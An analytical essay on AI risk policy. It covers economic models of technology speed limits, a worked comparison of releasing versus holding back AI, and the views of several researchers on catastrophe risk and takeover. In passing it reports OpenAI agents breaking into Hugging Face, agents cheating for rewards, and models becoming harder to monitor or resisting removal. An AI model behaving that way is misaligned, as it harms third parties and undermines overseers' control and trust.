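*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a paper by two MIT economists, combines learning by doing with learning by waiting in one model. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date, which could mean training more capable systems or giving them to more people. It learns both from scaling and from the passage of time. Some side effects might appear only when a technology is both widely used and several years old, so neither kind of learning can fully replace the other. Scaling is irreversible in the model, while delay postpones the benefits.

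The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. To address this, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses its own information to work out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. It revises the limit as it learns more. The company pays no tax below the limit and may go as slowly as it likes.

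Suppose a regulator allows 10 units of scale in the first year and 20 in the second if nothing alarming happens. A company that privately discovers a fault might stop at 6. Society would want it to stop too, since it suffers at least as much from a harmful technology as the company does. A company that wanted to reach 30 in the first year would be held to 10. The limit therefore restrains a reckless company but lets a well-informed one be more cautious than the regulator requires.

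Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the company might privately learn and however much it discounts harm to others. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. If the regulator might abandon a policy, a company could scale up quickly in the hope that the regulator would relent.

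An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why the limit has to be firm. It describes "weak optimism", in which a company grows confident enough to continue while society, with the same evidence, would still want it to stop. Suppose a safe technology is worth 1 to both of them, and a dangerous one is worth −10 to the company and −100 to society. The company continues whenever it thinks the probability of danger is below about 9 percent, but society would want it to continue only below about 1 percent. If several years without a disaster lower the company's estimate from 8 to 4 percent, it becomes more confident in a decision that is still bad for society. The paper shows that in such cases an ordinary tax on development can leave society with losses of any size, and that a hard quota prevents this.

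In an extension of the 2026 model, waiting can also make a dangerous technology safe, for instance by giving researchers time to solve a safety problem or legislators time to pass a law. This is less likely at larger scales, where harms are harder to mitigate. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the regulator has another reason to set it low. This is the closest that any of the four models comes to including adaptation, though here society adapts because time passes, and nobody has to use the technology first.

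An adaptive speed limit suits iterative deployment quite well, since it allows progress in steps that each depend on what people have learned. The proof guarantees that society is protected against mistakes about what the company knows and wants, but not against the regulator's own mistakes about how likely or severe the harm is. A regulator that starts with a 2 percent probability of harm will generally set a looser limit than one that starts with 20 percent, and both limits would count as optimal.

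Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. On 2 June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator would have had to decide what that breach implied about the next level of scale, and its decision would have depended partly on its initial estimate of the probability of harm.

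## What a moderate probability of catastrophe adds

In Gans's model, a planner who adopts no AI suffers no harm from it, so a higher probability of harm always weakens the case for adoption. Holding back a powerful AI system offers less protection, because the developer keeps building and testing it, and the system can still do damage from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A higher probability of catastrophe therefore makes both release and holding back look worse, and it isn't obvious which is affected more.

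### A comparison with imaginary numbers

Let p be the probability that advanced AI will have a fatal flaw, meaning one that would cause a catastrophe if nobody corrected it. Gradual release exposes and corrects the flaw in time with probability c. Holding back does so with probability h, through lab learning alone. Release also creates some extra risk, e, for instance by helping attackers or by provoking competitors to hurry. Then

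risk under release = p(1 − c) + e

risk under holding back = p(1 − h)

and release is safer only if

p(c − h) > e

Suppose h is 0.3 and e is 1 percent. These values, like the others below, are invented to show how the quantities combine. Someone who accepts continuity and the three premises might set c at 0.6, because she expects the flaw to appear first in a weaker system, in a form that developers can recognise and repair.

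Someone who rejects the premises might set c at 0.15, which is lower than h. A company that releases its models can still test them in the laboratory, so this person must think that release interferes with testing, perhaps because staff spend their time on products, or because several harmless releases persuade everyone that the next will be harmless too. If they thought only that public use teaches developers nothing, they would set c equal to h. Holding back would still be safer in that case, because it avoids the extra risk.

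| p | Release, premises granted | Release, premises denied | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 7% |
| 30% | 13% | 26.5% | 21% |

If the premises are true, release is safer than holding back whenever p is above about 3.3 percent. Its advantage grows from 2 percentage points when p is 10 percent to 8 points when p is 30 percent, so a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the safety case for release, contrary to what people usually assume. If the premises are false, holding back is safer at every p.

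For anyone whose estimate of p is in the moderate range, the premises in this example determine which policy is safer, while p affects how much safer it is and whether the benefit of learning outweighs the extra risk. If the extra risk is proportional to p, then p no longer affects whether the benefit outweighs it. For example, if release mainly brings the same fatal flaw closer, and e is always a tenth of p, release is safer whenever c exceeds h by more than 0.1, whatever p is. But some of the extra risk probably doesn't depend on p, since a criminal could use a perfectly obedient model to design a pathogen.

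### Two people who both say 10 percent

When people give a probability of catastrophe, they usually mean the chance that remains after the efforts they expect people to make to prevent it. Unlike p, their figure already includes their beliefs about correction.

Suppose, ignoring e, that two people both expect gradual release to continue. One thinks p is 25 percent and c is 0.6, so she puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent. The other thinks p is only 10.5 percent, but that release would almost never reveal a fatal flaw in time. He sets c at 0.05 and also arrives at 10 percent. If developers held back instead, with h at 0.3, her estimate would rise to 17.5 percent and his would fall to about 7.4 percent. They would give the same answer in a survey, but on safety grounds she should support release and he should oppose it.

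Someone using such a figure can easily count the same premises twice. Suppose a third person hears her say 10 percent, treats that as p, and applies her 60 percent chance of correction again. He gets a risk of 4 percent under release and 7 percent under holding back, when her beliefs imply 10 and 17.5. He understates both the danger and the advantage of release, which falls from 7.5 points to 3. A pessimist can make the reverse mistake by raising an estimate because warnings tend to fail, when the estimate was already high for that reason. It would be better to ask people for a separate figure for each policy.

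Paul Christiano has given figures close to this. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out his 2023 estimate of a 22 percent probability of AI takeover, with 15 percent from systems that humans build and the rest from systems that AI would build later. He also guessed that the 15 percent would be about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, although he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. He therefore expected people's efforts to remove about 70 percent of the danger from the systems they build. Those efforts include laboratory research, regulation and anything developers learn from release, so the 70 percent isn't an estimate of c. Someone who also said 15 percent, but because she thought AI was unlikely to seek power at all, would have much less reason to care which efforts people make.

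Christiano's other estimates depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time at 46 percent. Only the first falls in the moderate range. He also warned that his answers varied from day to day, perhaps from 33 to 66 percent, and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who give estimates of 10 and 30 percent may therefore be referring to different outcomes.

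In September 2026, two researchers who gave similar estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had made different choices about working at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. He put the chance that AI ends humanity at roughly 10 percent. In a discussion on the public television station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said Coxon had concluded that competition and the race with China prevented any company from developing AI safely, and wanted the government to step in. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, but he still worked there. Staying in a job isn't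 a policy on release, and people leave companies for many reasons, but nobody could have predicted from the estimates alone which of them would resign.

### When the number decides

Besides affecting safety, holding back a system delays whatever good it would do. Suppose someone denies the premises and thinks that the extra risk from release is a tenth of p, and that holding back lowers the probability of catastrophe by a quarter of p. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, then on her estimate holding back saves 200 million lives on average when p is 10 percent, and 2 million when p is 0.1 percent.

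If holding back would delay medical advances that would have saved 6 million people, release saves more lives when p is below 0.3 percent. A very low estimate can therefore justify release even if all the premises are false. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess, but Axios quotes him as saying that catastrophe from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who shares that view can support release without believing that it teaches developers anything.

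Everyone in the moderate range would still hold back in this example. But if 300 million people would die because of the delay, the dividing line rises to 15 percent. Two people who reject every premise could then disagree about release only because one puts the probability at 10 percent and the other at 20. Counting people who would live in later centuries would bring the line far down again, because extinction would prevent all those lives and a delay in medicine would not. The probability matters here because it determines how much benefit people should give up for a given improvement in safety, but they can't work that out without also deciding whose lives to count.

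The value of p also affects whether someone should look for a third policy. Release may be safer than holding back and still be very dangerous. If the premises are granted and p is 30 percent, release leaves a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a worldwide pause on development would leave a 6 percent risk whatever the value of p, because some countries would ignore it or because a government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Someone who puts p at 10 percent would then prefer release, which leaves a 5 percent risk, while someone who puts p at 30 percent would prefer the pause, even though they agree about every premise.

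Most people are also unsure whether the premises hold. Suppose someone gives some chance that c is 0.6 and otherwise sets it at 0.15. With h at 0.3 and e at 1 percent, release becomes safer only above these values of p:

| Chance that the premises hold | Release is safer if p is above |
|---|---|
| One third or less | Never |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 100% | 3% |

A person who thinks the premises are as likely to hold as to fail should therefore hold back if p is 10 percent and release if p is 20 percent. Within the moderate range, doubt about the premises can make the choice depend on p again. In such cases, however, the choice makes little difference to safety. At 20 percent, the risk is 13.5 percent under release and 14 percent under holding back. This person would probably gain more from testing the premises than from refining her estimate of p, and a restricted release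 might let her do that at little risk.

The table assumes that p is the same whether or not the premises hold. That is doubtful, because a flaw that developers can't foresee may also be more likely to reach a powerful system. Suppose the premises are equally likely to hold or fail, and p is 10 percent if they hold and 30 percent if they fail. The average is still 20 percent, but release now carries a risk of about 15.8 percent and holding back 14 percent, so holding back becomes the safer policy even though the average hasn't changed. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but similarly warns that "means are misleading" when the underlying probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude. A single estimate may average many worlds where the danger is slight with a few where it is extreme, and a release policy that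 suits the first kind may be disastrous in the second.

### Premises that hold only partly

The premises can be partly true. Developers might repair some kinds of failure reliably and others hardly at all, or get warnings that help but aren't sufficient. With h at 0.3 and e at 1 percent, release is safer if c is above 0.5 when p is 5 percent, 0.4 when p is 10 percent, and about 0.33 when p is 30 percent.

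Suppose two people are half convinced by the case for release, one with c at 0.45 and the other at 0.35. If p is 10 percent, the first should favour release and the second should favour holding back. Both should favour holding back if p is 5 percent, and release if it is 30 percent. The claim that premises matter more than p therefore holds best for people with strong views about the premises. For people with middling views, revising their estimate of p within the moderate range can reverse the choice.

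The chance of correction may also fall as systems become more capable, if stronger models hide their faults or resist removal. Suppose that c is 0.6 for the next model and falls by 0.05 with each one after that. Release then stops being safer at the fifth model if p is 10 percent, and at the seventh if p is 30 percent. Raising p from 10 to 30 percent delays the stopping point by two models, but anyone who believes c is falling will eventually have to stop in either case, and should decide beforehand what evidence would show that it is time to do so.

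It's not enough to show that c is falling, though, because h may be falling too. OpenAI's recent models have become harder to monitor, which weakens laboratory tests as much as learning from customers. If c and h both halve, to 0.3 and 0.15, and p is 10 percent, the risk under release rises from 5 to 8 percent and the risk under holding back from 7 to 8.5 percent. Release is still slightly safer, but both policies have become more dangerous. The decline is therefore a better argument for slowing development than for keeping finished models from the public.

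The extra risk from release could grow too. Releasing a model that can break into power stations adds far more danger than releasing one that writes mediocre phishing emails. If e rises from 1 to 3 percent while p is 10 percent, release is safer only if c is above 0.6. Someone who accepted every premise in the original example would then no longer have a safety reason to release.

### One policy, several dangers

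A single probability of catastrophe usually combines dangers that release would affect differently. Suppose there are three: a misaligned system that escapes human control, a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, and a small group that uses exclusive access to AI to seize power. Release might lower the misalignment risk from 7 to 4 percent because developers learn from it, and raise the terrorism risk from 1 to 5 percent because terrorists gain access.

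Someone who considers only those two dangers gets a total risk of 9 percent under release and 8 percent under holding back, so holding back looks safer. If a seizure of power adds 1 percent under release and 3 percent under holding back, the totals become 10 and 11 percent, and release looks safer. (Adding the figures slightly overstates the totals, because two of the disasters could happen together.) Someone whose estimate covers only human extinction might leave out the seizure of power, since everyone could survive it.

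*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, expresses concern about the third danger. It argues that a future controlled by a small group of unelected people would be bad even if everybody were well off, and therefore cautions against limiting advanced AI to "the blessed few" or reducing competition among developers. It accepts restrictions for safety but says they should address specific, measurable risks.

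That suggests withholding the most dangerous abilities and releasing the rest. In the example, a developer that released its system but reliably blocked work on pathogens might keep all three risks at their lower values, for a total of 6 percent. OpenAI tried something similar when it limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to selected testers. This approach depends on whether a developer can separate the dangerous abilities from the others. A biology student and a terrorist may ask many of the same questions, and a model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at attacking it. The approach also protects less against dangers nobody has measured yet, which worry people who doubt that early failures resemble later ones.

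### Reasons people have given

Belrose, Yudkowsky, Amodei and Christiano have each publicly stated a view of the danger and a preferred policy. The views of four prominent people can't show how common their reasoning is, but they show that the premises and the probability of catastrophe can support a policy in different ways.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in her September 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* that developers need feedback to align AI, because they will rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt and have to see a fault before they can correct it. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well. She also feared that unused computing power could cause a jump in AI capabilities when a pause ended, since she expected the price-performance of chips to improve 16-fold in a decade.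 She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs of this kind.

Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent, "a tail risk worth considering", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose said this figure excluded misuse. She had already rejected a pause on other grounds, so the number wasn't her main reason, though it makes the conclusion easier to reach. She thought enforcing a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent tyranny. A 2 percent risk of tyranny is enough to rule out a pause if AI carries a 1 percent risk, but the pause might still be worth it if AI carries a 20 percent risk. With a moderate estimate, she would need much stronger premises to reject a pause.

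Her argument also supports building and studying strong models more than it supports selling them. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on and mostly produced theory, some of it misleading. But a laboratory can experiment on a model it hasn't released. Some later evidence also counts against her optimism about training. She expected training to weaken any secret plan that didn't help an AI earn good feedback. In 2026, however, OpenAI found that some of its agents had earned rewards by cheating, so training can also strengthen the behaviour developers want to remove.

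Yudkowsky also argues from premises, chiefly his claim about the first critical attempt, but reaches the opposite policy. In March 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which he said governments should enforce with airstrikes on data centres if necessary. MIRI's essay *The Problem* calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of settling on a middling estimate because both sides can tell plausible stories. They argue that anyone could write hundreds of stories that end with exactly eight whales in the world, all of them purple, without making that outcome likely. They want readers to judge the arguments and base their forecast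 on them.

The choice between release and holding back matters little to Yudkowsky, because he expects both to fail. If p is 95 percent and c and h are both 0.05, the risk is about 91 percent under release and 90 percent under holding back. He therefore has good reason to want companies to stop building, and no reason to spend much effort on choosing between the two. His premises explain why he thinks release won't save anyone, but to accept military action he must also think the danger is very likely. Someone who agreed with him about the first critical attempt, but put the chance of a fatal flaw at 5 percent, might well support a moratorium but oppose a war to enforce it.

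A less certain pessimist could even prefer release. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right and humanity is lost under either policy, and a 20 percent chance that the premises hold and p is 10 percent. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 81 percent under release and 81.4 percent under holding back. The first scenario accounts for nearly all of that probability, but she should base her choice on the second because only there does the policy affect the outcome.

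Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a moderate probability of catastrophe and doesn't derive a release policy from it. On 17 September 2025 he said there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His category of bad outcomes is wider than extinction. His January 2026 essay covers AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports. In it he argued that democracies have to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. This judgement weighs dangers that call for speed against dangers that call for caution, and a person could accept it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10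 percent or at 40.

Amodei seems to have less faith in adaptation than OpenAI does. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, while AI has gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If institutions are that slow, the public may not be ready for each model when it arrives, which is a reason to restrict access at first. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a version with safeguards in June, citing the state of its safeguards both times. Amodei's estimate of the probability of catastrophe could have determined how strong those safeguards had to be, but a change in that estimate is unlikely to explain why Anthropic made two different decisions within three months.

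Christiano comes closest to using the size of the danger as a reason. In "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation" (2023), he supported policies under which a developer commits in advance to stop scaling up its models unless it has adequate safeguards. Such policies are compatible with releasing models in steps, and they depend on developers being able to detect dangerous abilities in time to stop. But he wrote that the risk from rapid development was very large and that even very good policies of this kind wouldn't eliminate it. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, though he expected it to have serious drawbacks and be politically difficult. He would have had little reason to mention such a pause if he had thought the remaining risk was tiny.

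On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as expecting that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case most people could die. He gave no percentage. His warning depends on how well alignment research goes, so a developer such as OpenAI could accept it and continue if the research succeeds, but would have a strong reason to stop if it doesn't.
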